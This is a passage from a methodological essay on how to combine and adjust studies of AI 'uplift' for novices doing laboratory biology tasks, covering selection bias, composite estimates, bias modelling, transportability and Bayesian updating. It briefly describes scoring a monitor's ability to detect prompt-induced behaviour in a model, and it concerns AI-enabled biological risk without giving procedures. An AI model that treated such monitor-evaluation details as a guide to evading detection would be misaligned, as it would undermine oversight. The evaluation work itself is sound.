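The highest estimate can never fall as more studies come out, so a regulator who relied on it would tend to become more alarmed as small trials accumulated. It also tends to come from the least precise studies. If one of the ten has a standard error of 0.2 and the other nine have 0.7, the precise study will produce the highest estimate less than 1% of the time. The highest headline result in this field is the UK AI Security Institute's ratio of almost five, and outsiders can't tell how wide its interval is.

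If the true effects differ between studies, a high estimate partly reflects a larger true effect. Suppose the true ratios are centred on 2 but vary between the ten studies with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the same as the standard error. The highest estimate will then typically be about 5.8, and the true ratio in that study about 3.4. AI does help more than average in that study's setting, but chance also raised the estimate.

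One remedy is to use separate data for choosing and estimating. Reflection did this when testing how well a monitor could detect certain behaviours in its Beam model. For each question, it collected 30 responses with a prompt designed to change the model's behaviour and 30 without. It used 18 of each to select the questions where the prompt clearly had an effect, and scored the monitor on the remaining 12 of each. Using the same responses for both would have favoured effects that chance had exaggerated.

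An uplift team could choose its most promising task using half of the participants and estimate the effect with the other half. The laboratory trial had too few successes to be split this way. The equivalent for published studies is to repeat the one with the highest estimate and use only the new result. Until someone does, a cautious reader would do better to use the upper end of the interval from the most relevant study than the highest estimate. Both are deliberately high, but the upper end moves closer to the true effect as the study grows. How much caution is appropriate depends on how harmful it would be to overestimate or underestimate the effect.

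### Choosing one outcome from a study

A reader who has settled on a single study can still choose among its outcomes. The laboratory trial has many, including final success and an intermediate milestone for each task.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio | p-value | Planned before the team knew who was in which group? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 | Yes, as the primary outcome |
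| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Cell culture, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 | Yes, as a supporting analysis |
| Molecular cloning, success | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.752 | Yes |
| Molecular cloning, milestone | 28.6% | 23.7% | 1.21 | 0.307 | Yes |
| Virus production, milestone | 13.0% | 13.2% | 0.99 | 0.607 | Yes |
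| RNA task, milestone | 18.2% | 9.2% | 1.97 | 0.084 | Yes |
| "Typical" task | – | – | 1.42 | – | No |

For molecular cloning, the direction of the effect depends on whether a writer chooses a milestone or final success. One writer could accurately report that slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, while another could accurately report that AI doubled the number of novices who reached a milestone (14 with AI, 7 without) and that the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps.

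The choice of statistical test can also affect whether a result is significant. On the preliminary task, measuring small volumes accurately, the AI group did significantly better in a test that compares how quickly people in each group succeed throughout the trial (p = 0.016). The difference in average time to success was not significant (p = 0.36). The first test is one-sided, so it can detect only a benefit from AI, but doubling its p-value to allow for harm still gives 0.032.

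Hong and colleagues' descriptions of their results can give opposite impressions when quoted separately. In their abstract, they report no significant difference in the success rate of individual tasks, while in their discussion they write that AI access "did improve cell culture performance". The two statements are compatible because the second refers to the time and number of attempts people needed.

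Their tables contain 31 p-values for differences between the two groups in success, milestones or time. Four are below 0.05, three of them for cell culture. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, one or two would be that low by chance. The tests overlap heavily because the same people produced all the results, so the four can't count as separate discoveries. The evidence for faster success at cell culture is reasonably good, and much stronger than the evidence that AI doubled progress on the RNA task, even though the RNA ratio is larger.

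Pre-registration limits this kind of selection by the researchers. Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome in advance, and they registered a detailed analysis plan before learning which group each participant was in. When the low number of successes made their original test unsuitable, they replaced it before seeing the results by group. The replacement did not change the conclusion, since the original test would have given a p-value of about 0.64 instead of 0.759.

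However, pre-registration doesn't stop a journalist or company from quoting the cell culture result alone, although readers can check the plan and see that it was not the main outcome. Registering an outcome also doesn't make it informative. So few people completed the core tasks that the unplanned "typical task" estimate is more useful here, as long as anyone who quotes it also gives the primary result and says which one was planned.

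In the in silico study, "the largest effect" could also mean any of three tests. Zhang and colleagues give the human pathogen test as their most extreme case, but the ratio was higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the largest gain in percentage points was on a coding task, where the average rose from 16.7% to 77.8%.

To choose an outcome fairly, the reader has to start from the decision. If the concern is that novices could complete a whole sequence of work, a higher pass rate for cell culture is not enough, because people who pass that step may fail a later one. It would be the right result to use if other evidence had already identified cell culture as the main obstacle, but the reader would need to have said so before looking at the table.

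### Mixing groups from different studies

A composite estimate combines parts of several studies, for example one study's baseline with another's AI group. This can produce an effect that neither study found. Consider two invented studies:

| | Without AI | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 5% | 10% | 2 |
| Study B | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| A's baseline, B's AI group | 5% | 40% | 8 |
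| B's baseline, A's AI group | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

Both studies found that AI doubles success. One mixture makes the effect eightfold, and the other makes AI look harmful. The reason is that the composite multiplies the effect of AI by the difference between the studies' baselines:

40 / 5 = (40 / 20) × (20 / 5) = 2 × 4

Only the 2 comes from AI, while the 4 arises because study B had an easier task or more able participants. Random assignment made the groups alike within each study, but nothing made the participants alike across the two studies.

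Real numbers can give results just as absurd. Dividing the 68.8% who succeeded at cell culture with AI by the 5% accuracy of the in silico study's internet group gives a ratio of 14. Dividing the 17% accuracy of the in silico AI group by the 55.3% who succeeded at cell culture without AI gives 0.3. Nobody would publish these ratios, but less obvious mixtures are common. For example, Reflection compares Beam's 61% on the human pathogen test with human experts' reference score of 31%. As Reflection notes, those experts answered sets of questions matched to their specialties, while Beam answered all 100.

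Researchers might also use the laboratory trial to build another composite. According to the METR post, the trial is valuable because it establishes how often novices succeed without AI, which should help people judge what a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial would mean for security. That is a good use of a baseline, but it would be a mistake for a later team to save money by using the 6.6% from 2025 in place of its own internet group. If 20% of its participants would have succeeded without AI, and AI made no difference, the team would report a threefold effect.

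### Combining estimates for separate steps

A more tempting composite takes each step of a process from whichever study seems to measure it best. Suppose a task has two steps, and two studies give these risk ratios:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study C | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Study D | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Arithmetic mean for each step | 2.25 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Higher estimate for each step | 4 | 4 | 16 |
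| Geometric mean for each step | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |

Both studies found that AI doubles success overall, but they disagree about which step it helps with. Taking the arithmetic mean of the two estimates for each step and multiplying the results gives 5.1, more than twice what either study found. Multiplying the higher estimates for the two steps, perhaps as a precaution, gives 16, which is eight times what either study found.

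The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 4 and 0.5 it is √2, or 1.41. It gives the right total because taking it is equivalent to averaging the logarithms, which turn the multiplication of steps into addition. The analyst therefore gets the same total whether they average the studies or combine the steps first.

This works only if each study keeps the same weight at every step. An analyst might give study C 80% of the weight for step 1 and 20% for step 2 because it measured step 1 more precisely. The combined estimates would then be 2.6 for each step and 7.0 overall. Weighting by precision is standard in meta-analysis, so an analyst can reintroduce the problem without making an obvious mistake.

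Theorists of judgement aggregation, who study how groups can combine their members' opinions, know a similar problem as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three reviewers judge whether a novice with AI could manage both the planning and the laboratory work for a harmful task:

| | Planning possible? | Laboratory work possible? | Both possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
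| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A chair who takes a vote on each step will conclude that the novice could do both, while a chair who asks only for the overall verdict will conclude that the novice could not. The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each reviewer's answers are consistent. A composite estimate is also built step by step, so it can contradict most of its sources. In the example with studies C and D, it contradicts both.

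The step-by-step procedure can still be valid. If reviewer 2 knew a lot about planning and nothing about laboratories, and reviewer 3 the reverse, the chair would be right to ask each about their own subject and ignore their overall verdicts. Similarly, if study C had tested step 1 well and step 2 badly, and study D the reverse, the true overall ratio might be 16. But the analyst needs evidence that each measurement was done well, and a high result is not such evidence.

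### When the steps fit together

A composite is sound if it meets four conditions:

- The analyst has fixed a causal model in advance, meaning which steps the process has, which are necessary and which study will supply each estimate.
- The success rate for each step applies to people who have completed the steps before it.
- The studies have comparable baselines, including similar participants, time limits and pass marks.
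- The final interval includes the uncertainty from every step.

The second condition is easy to overlook. In the laboratory trial, multiplying the overall success rates for the three core tasks gives 1.2% for the internet group (55.3% × 18.4% × 11.8%) and 2.0% for the AI group (68.8% × 15.6% × 18.2%). This composite predicts about one completion in the internet group and between one and two in the AI group, a risk ratio of 1.6. In fact, five people finished in the internet group and four in the AI group, a ratio of 0.79.

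The multiplication fails because the tasks are connected. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, so multiplying the two success rates counts cell culture twice. People who are good at one task also tend to be good at others. Using the rate among those who passed the earlier steps solves both problems:

| | Cell culture | Virus production, among those who passed cell culture | Cloning, among those who passed both | All three |
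|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 42 of 76 | 9 of 42 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 76 |
| With AI | 53 of 77 | 14 of 53 | 4 of 14 | 4 of 77 |
| Risk ratio | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Now the three ratios multiply to 0.79, as they should. But only the first and last columns compare groups that random assignment made alike. If AI helped some weaker participants through the early tasks, the remaining participants in the AI group would be weaker on average and would succeed at cloning less often, even if AI did no harm there. The 0.51 also comes from only nine successes, so using it in another composite as "the effect of AI on cloning" would be unwise.

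This is harder with two separate studies. If one tests planning and the other gives new participants a ready-made plan to carry out, the second does not measure how well people would carry out plans they wrote themselves. Those people may be more able than the average recruit, or their plans may be worse than the ready-made one.

Hong and colleagues' pre-trial forecast was a fairly careful composite of estimates for three tasks. Pilot simulations gave success rates without and with AI of 53% and 58% for cell culture, 58.5% and 85.5% for cloning, and 42% and 63% for virus production. If the tasks were independent, 13% of participants would complete all three without AI and 31% with it. The team assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture were more likely to succeed at virus production, which raised the forecasts to 18.8% and 40.4%. The forecast was still far too high, mainly because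 the inputs for cloning and virus production were wrong, and accounting for one connection between tasks could not correct them.

Each step multiplied into the estimate adds uncertainty, because squared standard errors add on the logarithmic scale. The product for in silico work and a typical laboratory task is 4.8, with an interval of roughly 2.3 to 10. Using the laboratory trial's main result instead gives 2.7, with an interval of 0.8 to 9.5. These intervals cover only chance variation within the two studies, not doubt about whether the studies represent independent stages of an attack. Full risk models chain many more steps, often using expert estimates for missing numbers, so the same conditions apply to them.

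### Comparing models through a common comparator

An indirect comparison is a safer way to connect studies that tested different things. It compares the effects measured within each study, not a group in one study with a group in another. Suppose study A had tested one model against the internet and study B had tested a different model against the internet. Comparing the AI groups, 10% against 40%, would suggest that B's model is four times as helpful, but the effect is 2 in both studies, which suggests that the models help equally. Network meta-analysis extends this to many studies and treatments, combining direct and indirect comparisons in one statistical model.

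Trials that compare two AI models are a natural use for this method. The trial of Beam against Kimi K3 by Reflection had no internet group, but if another trial had compared Kimi K3 with the internet, the two could be linked:

Beam vs internet = (Beam vs Kimi K3) × (Kimi K3 vs internet)

For example, suppose people succeed 0.8 times as often with Beam as with Kimi K3 (interval 0.44 to 1.44), and 2.5 times as often with Kimi K3 as with the internet (1.39 to 4.50). Beam's ratio against the internet would be 2.0, with an interval of 0.9 to 4.6. This interval is wider than either of the other two because it includes the uncertainty of both trials.

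Linking trials in this way could reveal a gradual increase that separate trials miss. If each of five successive models raises the success rate by a factor of 1.2 over the one before, each trial may find little added risk, even though the combined increase is a factor of about 2.5.

The method assumes transitivity, which means that the trials must be similar in anything that changes the size of the effect, such as the participants' expertise or the kind of task. Anthropic's ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 don't meet this condition, because both the participants and the tasks differed. An indirect comparison would give 1.97 / 2.53 = 0.78, as if the newer model were less helpful.

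The common comparator must also be the same in both trials. Reflection's participants could use only their assigned model. A trial that gave people both Kimi K3 and the internet would not provide the missing link, because the combination may help more than the model alone. Internet access also changes as a comparator over time, as search engines add AI features and more AI-written material appears online.

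Analysts also have to choose a scale on which the effect stays roughly constant when the baseline changes. A high baseline limits how large a risk ratio can be, and odds ratios may not stay constant either. If a network contains both direct and indirect evidence about the same two models, analysts can check whether the direct and indirect estimates agree. If they don't, at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

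For now, the uplift studies don't form a useful network. None of the other main studies tested Kimi K3, so no chain of comparisons links Beam to the internet condition. Reflection's result would also be a weak link, because the ratio of its average scores rises from 0.06 to about 0.36 when the one high-scoring Kimi user is excluded.

Future trials could fix this cheaply by including the same older model as an extra group. According to METR, the laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, but most of such a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But dividing the same number of people among more groups makes each comparison less precise. A trial with nine successes in two groups would need many more participants to support a third.

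## Adjusting each study before combining it

An analyst can keep all the studies and adjust each one to address the same question before combining them, rather than averaging them as they stand or discarding most of them. The adjustments come partly from data and partly from judgement, and the combined estimate is only as reliable as the reasons for those adjustments.

### The target question

The analyst first writes down the question the combined estimate should answer, specifying the actor, the model, its safeguards, the comparator and the task. For example, the question might be how many times as often novices would complete a typical laboratory task using a leading model from late 2026 with its safety filters off as they would using the internet alone.

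The target determines which corrections each study needs. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, so it needs no correction for safeguards here. It would probably overstate the effect of a product with its filters on. A developer deciding whether to release a filtered chatbot and a government worried about stolen models would therefore adjust the same studies differently.

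### Shifting and widening each estimate

In *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009) developed a method for adjusting studies before combining them, using eight studies of a preventive injection for pregnant women. A UK health body had to decide whether to offer the injection routinely. Only one of the studies was a randomized trial, and many differed from British practice in dose, timing or outcome.

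After defining the target, the analyst imagines an ideal version of each study, with the same planned participants, comparison and outcome but no flaws. Differences between the real study and this ideal version are called internal biases. One source of internal bias in the laboratory trial is that four control participants admitted using AI. External biases are differences between the ideal version and the target. The age of the trial's models is a source of external bias, because even a perfect trial in summer 2025 could not have tested a model from late 2026.

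Assessors then estimate how far each bias could have moved the result. They give a 67% range, which they think is twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. Turner and colleagues chose this over a 95% range because people judge moderate levels of certainty better than high ones.

Suppose an assessor thinks a bias multiplied the study's ratio by something between L and U. On the logarithmic scale, the centre and spread of the bias are:

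μ = (ln L + ln U) / 2

σ = (ln U − ln L) / 2

The analyst subtracts μ from the logarithm of the study's ratio, which shifts the estimate, and adds σ² to the logarithm's squared standard error, which widens the interval. If a study has several independent biases, the analyst sums their μs and σ²s first. The analyst then combines the adjusted studies in an ordinary random-effects average.

In the pregnancy example, the unadjusted average was an odds ratio of 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46), meaning the injection greatly reduced the odds of a harmful immune reaction. After adjustment, it was 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56). The estimate changed little, but its variance almost tripled. The largest study lost the most precision because recruiting more people reduces chance error but not bias.

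The estimated variation between the studies' true effects also fell to zero. Turner and colleagues use this figure to judge how well the adjustments have dealt with the biases, but it is a weak test because wide enough bias ranges will make almost any set of studies agree. In their example, the adjusted estimates were closer together, but each study's uncertainty had also grown a lot.

### An example with two uplift studies

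The laboratory trial estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, and the in silico study's odds ratio converts to a risk ratio of about 3.6. The bias ranges below are invented, and the example ignores internal biases.

Suppose an assessor believes that mid-2025 models gave between half and all of the ratio that a late-2026 model would give, and that written tasks produce a ratio one to four times as high as laboratory tasks do.

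| Study | Measured ratio | Biases (67% range) | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Older models: × 0.5 to 1 | 2.0 (0.8 to 5.1) |
| In silico study | 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3) | Older models: × 0.5 to 1; written tasks: × 1 to 4 | 2.5 (0.5 to 12) |

For the laboratory trial, μ is −0.35 and σ is 0.35. Subtracting −0.35 from ln 1.42 gives 0.70, or a ratio of 2.0. The in silico estimate falls because the correction for written tasks is larger than the one for older models. The in silico study had the narrower interval before adjustment, but its share of the weight in a fixed-effect average drops from 72% to 26%, so the laboratory trial now has more influence.

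The adjusted studies average 2.1, with an interval of 1.0 to 4.7. That interval is slightly too narrow because it treats the two corrections for older models as independent. If the assessor is wrong about how much models have improved, both corrections are wrong in the same direction. Turner and colleagues warn that biases are probably correlated across studies and that their method ignores this. Treating the correction as shared gives a wider interval of 0.9 to 5.1. More trials of mid-2025 models would not narrow the interval much, since even with unlimited trials it would run from half the estimate to twice the estimate.

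Turner and colleagues also separate biases that add a fixed amount to the effect from biases that scale with it. A drug's dose belongs to the second kind, since doubling the dose of a useless drug still has no effect. But a newer model can have a large effect even when its predecessor had none, because it may give right advice where the predecessor gave wrong advice. The example therefore uses a fixed shift on the logarithmic scale. The drawback is that if the laboratory trial had found a ratio of exactly 1, the adjustment would have turned it into 1.4, and all of that apparent uplift would have come from the assessor.

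### Down-weighting with a power prior

A power prior is a simpler way to use a less relevant study. The analyst chooses a number *a* between 0 and 1 and gives the study only that fraction of its normal influence:

posterior ∝ initial prior × likelihood of the relevant data × (likelihood of the other data)^*a*

The likelihood is how probable the observed data would be for each possible effect size, and ∝ means "is proportional to". With *a* = 0.5, for example, 53 successes among 77 people count as 26.5 successes among 38.5 people. The success rate stays the same, but the analysis treats it as coming from half as many participants.

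If the laboratory trial keeps its full weight and the in silico study is the one to discount, a simple fixed-effect average gives:

| *a* for the in silico study | Combined ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignore it) | 1.4 (0.7 to 2.6) |
| 0.25 | 2.0 (1.2 to 3.3) |
| 0.5 | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.6) |
| 1 (full weight) | 2.8 (2.0 to 3.9) |

The analyst can get almost any answer between 1.4 and 2.8 by choosing *a*. The analyst could instead estimate *a* from how well the studies agree, but two studies contain very little information about it.

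A more serious problem is that down-weighting a study does not correct its estimate. If written tests overstate the effect on laboratory work, they still pull the average up at a quarter of their weight. At *a* = 0.25 the combined interval excludes 1 (no effect), although the interval from the laboratory trial alone includes it. Turner and colleagues object to weighting by quality scores partly because it also ignores the direction of a bias. A power prior makes more sense for a study that could be wrong in either direction, such as an older trial of the same task with patchy records.

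Widening an estimate also reduces its weight. In the earlier example, widening left the in silico study with about 6% of its original weight, as if *a* were 0.06. But the 6% came from stated beliefs about the biases, and a critic can dispute each belief separately.

### Transporting a result to other people

Some differences need less guesswork. If a study recruited more biology students than the target population contains, the analyst can calculate results separately for students and others and then reweight them. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the general problem transportability, and give this formula for the simplest case:

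P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here y is success, x is AI access, and z is a characteristic people had before the study, such as education. "do(x)" means the researchers set who has access, and the asterisk marks the target population. The analyst multiplies the study's success rate for each value of z by that group's share of the target population, then adds up the results. The analyst does this once with AI and once without.

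Here is an invented example:

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Share of study | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology students | 16% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Others | 4% | 8% | 50% | 90% |

In the study, 10% succeed without AI and 14% with it, a ratio of 1.4. In the target population, the success rates are 5.2% and 9.2%, a ratio of 1.8. AI adds 4 percentage points for everyone, but the target population has a lower baseline, so its ratio is higher.

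The formula is valid only if people with the same z would respond the same way in both populations. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) gives the example of estimating the effect of a remedial education programme in Mumbai from a trial in Vadodara. Reweighting the results by family income works if children whose families earn the same would benefit equally in both cities.

Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can fail when z is only a proxy for the variable that changes the effect. In their example, age changes how people respond to a treatment, but researchers have measured only language skill, which is related to age. If people in one city acquire the skill younger, people with the same score in two cities may differ in age and so respond differently. The analyst can't detect this problem from the measured data and has to know why the populations differ.

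For uplift studies, determination is probably such a missing variable. A volunteer and an attacker may both have two years of biology, but the attacker may keep trying for longer after a failure. Reweighting by education would not correct for that difference. Reweighting also cannot estimate results for groups that a study did not include. No one in the laboratory trial had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so reweighting its participants cannot show how trained virologists would perform.

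Researchers have often used a cruder method. According to *Transporting*, a tutorial on the subject, some have extrapolated absolute effects to other populations by assuming a constant ratio. With a target baseline of 5.2% and the study's ratio of 1.4, this method would predict 7.3% success with AI instead of the correct 9.2%. *Data integration in causal inference*, a review of methods for combining data sources, advises analysts to routinely check how their results change if the assumption of similar responses fails.

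### Why meta-regression cannot supply the corrections

It would be better to learn the size of each correction from the studies than to ask assessors for it. Meta-regression tries to do this by fitting an equation such as:

log ratio = b₀ + b₁ × (laboratory task) + b₂ × (long time limit) + ...

Each coefficient estimates how much one feature changes the effect. The main uplift studies differ in at least ten features, from the participants' expertise to who ran the trial. Ten features plus b₀ make eleven unknowns, and there are about ten studies. With that many unknowns, infinitely many combinations of values can fit all the results exactly, including some that make opposite predictions about the next study.

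Using fewer features doesn't solve the problem, because the features occur together. For instance, the laboratory trial combined physical work with a long time limit, so an equation could not separate their effects. Among the main studies, every trial run by a developer graded written work, while outsiders ran both laboratory trials, so any coefficient for "run by a developer" would partly measure the effect of the type of task.

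If an analyst runs ten independent tests, one per feature, at the usual 0.05 cut-off and keeps the significant features, there is a 40% chance of keeping at least one even if none of them matters.

Bias adjustment can work with two studies because assessors supply these coefficients instead of estimating them from the studies' results. Where a study has detailed evidence about why people succeeded or failed, that evidence is a better source for the coefficients.

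### What the laboratory transcripts add

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans published such evidence for the laboratory trial's molecular cloning task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from SecureBio and RAND, examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a step in which participants used a computer and had to choose the right materials and method before starting the physical work.

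Of the 77 people with AI access, 60 requested materials for the task, and the original coding counted 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Many of those 56 had requested several items that included the correct ones, then used the wrong combination. Because the coding counted their requests as correct and only 12 people completed the task, hands-on work looked like the main obstacle.

Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step by what people used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded.

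| | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Passed the computational step | 56 | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 | 12 |
| Completion rate among those who passed | 21% | 41% |

The recoding changes what the trial implies about better models, but not the trial's result, since the same 12 people succeeded. Under the original coding, perfect advice on this step could have helped only four more people pass it, which at a 21% completion rate means about one more success. Under the recoding, 31 people who requested materials failed at a step where a model should be able to help.

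The team found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. On this step, the older models recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much worse, which matters because novices often don't know what information to include. These findings concern the quality of the advice and don't show how many novices would ask for it, believe it and follow it.

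### A what-if calculation for newer models

Suppose that with a newer model, 54 of the 60 people who requested materials passed the computational step, and that 41% of them went on to complete the task. The number 54 is an assumption for illustration, not a measured result. The expected number of successes is:

54 × 12/29 = 22.3

Dividing by all 77 participants gives about 29%, compared with the 16% who actually succeeded. The internet group's rate was 18%, so the risk ratio would rise from 0.85 to about 1.6.

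The weakest assumption is probably that the 25 people who would newly pass are as able in the laboratory as the 29 who passed in the trial. Those 29 chose correctly despite unreliable models, perhaps because they were more careful or understood more biology. Rodriguez and colleagues say it is impossible to know whether the 25 would have failed later for another reason, and they say only that the rate could be as high as 41%.

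| Completion rate among the 25 who newly pass | Total successes | Success rate | Ratio to internet group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41%, the same as the others | 22 | 29% | 1.6 |
| 21%, half as high | 17 | 22% | 1.2 |
| 0% | 12 | 16% | 0.85 |

Pearl and Bareinboim's framework shows where this assumption enters. AI access itself affects whether people pass the step, so reweighting by characteristics they had beforehand is not enough. The correct formula needs two numbers for the new model: how many people would pass with it, and how many of those would then succeed. The what-if calculation uses a guess for the first number and data from people who used older models for the second.

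It also makes several other assumptions:

- The 17 people who never requested materials would still not do so. A better model might get some of them started, which would raise the estimate.
- The newer model would help no more with the physical work than the older ones did. If it did help more, the estimate would be too low.
- Passing the step sooner would not leave people more time to repeat the physical work. It probably would.
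- The rate of 41% is exact. With only 29 people, its 95% interval runs from about 25% to 59%, so the 29% in the result could be anywhere from 18% to 42% from this source alone.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak would defend the first assumption, that the newly passing group could manage the physical work. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that novices can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision or weeks without it. They estimate that learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to adapt one takes months to years. An eight-week trial falls in the middle of this scale, so their argument makes 41% plausible but doesn't show that it is right. They also work at SecureBio, so the two analyses are not fully independent.

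The calculation covers only cloning, one of the three core tasks that the trial's main outcome required. Of the 14 people with AI who completed the other two, four also completed cloning. If a newer model raised their success by the same factor as in the what-if, seven or eight of them, instead of four, would complete all three tasks, and the main risk ratio would be about 1.5 instead of 0.79. That figure is too weak to rely on because it multiplies four successes by an assumption, but it shows how much the trial's result could depend on one kind of mistake that newer models may no longer make.

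A new trial would be the best test. A cheaper one would give novices newer models for the computational step alone and replace the assumed 54 with a measured number. Having people recode both groups' notebooks without knowing which group each came from would also show whether the older models led participants to make worse choices than they would have made with the internet.

### Do adjustments just add the analyst's opinion?

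An analyst who wants a high estimate can believe that models have improved enormously, and one who wants a low estimate can believe that written tests hardly matter. In the example with two studies, changing one belief has these effects:

| Assessor's beliefs | Combined ratio |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 2.1 (0.9 to 5.1) |
| Written tasks are as likely to understate the effect as to overstate it (× 0.5 to 2) | 2.3 (1.0 to 5.7) |
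| Older models gave as little as a quarter of the ratio (× 0.25 to 1) | 3.0 (0.7 to 13) |

Turner and colleagues reply that analysts always make judgements, and that excluding some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and treating the rest as perfect is a stronger judgement. Presenting an unadjusted average as the answer to the target question amounts to setting every μ and every σ to zero. That means claiming to know that a 2026 model helps exactly as much as a 2025 one, which hardly anyone believes. Pearl and Bareinboim similarly note that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

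This reply is right about averages, but it doesn't prove that adjusting an estimate improves it, because a badly judged correction can move the estimate further from the truth. And someone who reports that the laboratory trial found a ratio of 0.79 for its own participants and models assumes nothing about 2026. People assume zero bias only when they use that figure to answer another question.

In the pregnancy example, opinion mattered little, as the four assessors' separate results ranged from 0.25 to 0.31. But all four had co-written the paper and had years of medical experience with similar biases to draw on. In *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis*, Rhodes, Turner and colleagues set out to combine expert opinion with evidence on the size of biases from a large collection of earlier meta-analyses. Uplift research has no such collection, and assessors who disagree about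 the pace of AI progress could differ far more than those four did.

Turner and colleagues recommend three precautions to limit the assessors' own bias. Assessors should judge external biases without seeing the results, stakeholders should approve the assessors in advance when a decision is politically sensitive, and analysts should show each assessor's result separately when opinions really diverge. The first is hard to follow for uplift studies because most experts already know the results. The workload is manageable, since four assessors could get through a dozen studies in about 130 hours in total at the rate Turner and colleagues report.

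An analyst can also calculate how large a bias would have to be to change the decision. If a ratio of 3 would justify stricter safeguards, the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 would have to understate the target by a factor of 2.1. People who disagree about the best estimate of the bias may still agree on whether a factor of 2.1 is plausible.

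## Combining the evidence through expert judgement

An expert who has read the studies can combine them by judgement into a single probability, such as the chance that AI at least doubles novices' success rate in the laboratory. Unlike a formula, an expert can use evidence of any kind, including laboratory notebooks, benchmark scores and the history of past attacks. But the estimates are only useful if each expert adjusts theirs by the right amount in response to each study, and if whoever combines the estimates doesn't count a study once for every expert who read it.

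### Updating on the laboratory counts

Bayesian updating tells an expert how far to move:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. An expert could use these results to compare two hypotheses, that AI has no effect and that AI doubles the success rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under the other.

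The quick calculation takes the internet group's 6.6% as the true baseline. Each participant with AI then had a 6.6% chance of success if AI has no effect, and a 13.2% chance if it doubles success. Four people succeeded and 73 failed, so the likelihood ratio is:

(0.0658⁴ × 0.9342⁷³) / (0.1316⁴ × 0.8684⁷³) = 12.9

On this calculation, the trial favours "no effect" by about 13 to 1. But the calculation assumes a baseline of exactly 6.6%, an estimate that comes from five successes among 76 people and has a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. If AI does double the success rate, the most likely explanation of the data is that the internet group was somewhat lucky.

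A fairer calculation lets each hypothesis have the baseline that fits it best. With no effect, that is 9/153, or 5.9%, for everyone. With a doubling, it is 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it, which predicts about three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group. The likelihood ratio now has to cover both groups:

(0.0588⁹ × 0.9412¹⁴⁴) / (0.0388⁵ × 0.9612⁷¹ × 0.0775⁴ × 0.9225⁷³) = 2.6

The evidence against a doubling shrinks from 13 to 1 to 2.6 to 1. For larger effects, the error from fixing the baseline is enormous:

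| "No effect" compared with | Odds for "no effect", baseline fixed at 6.6% | Odds for "no effect", baseline fitted |
|---|---|---|
| AI multiplies success by 1.4 | 2.1 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| AI multiplies success by 2 | 13 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| AI multiplies success by 3.4 | 5,500 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

A full Bayesian analysis would average over the possible baselines instead of picking the best one, so it also needs a prior for the baseline. The ratio for a doubling is again about 2.6 if that prior makes every order of magnitude equally likely, and about 4 if it makes every baseline from 0% to 50% equally likely.

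Suppose an expert was 80% sure that AI doubles success and 20% sure that it has no effect. The quick calculation, which treats the estimated baseline as known, would lower the expert's confidence in a doubling to 24%, while the fairer one would lower it only to 61%. Two people who start with the same belief and read the same trial could therefore disagree about which hypothesis is more likely, because they used different calculations.

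### What forecasters expected

The forecasts of 12% and 27% mentioned earlier come from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran before the trial's results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The main question was what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

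| Respondents | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI | Ratio of the medians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | 8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 points |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | −1.4 points |

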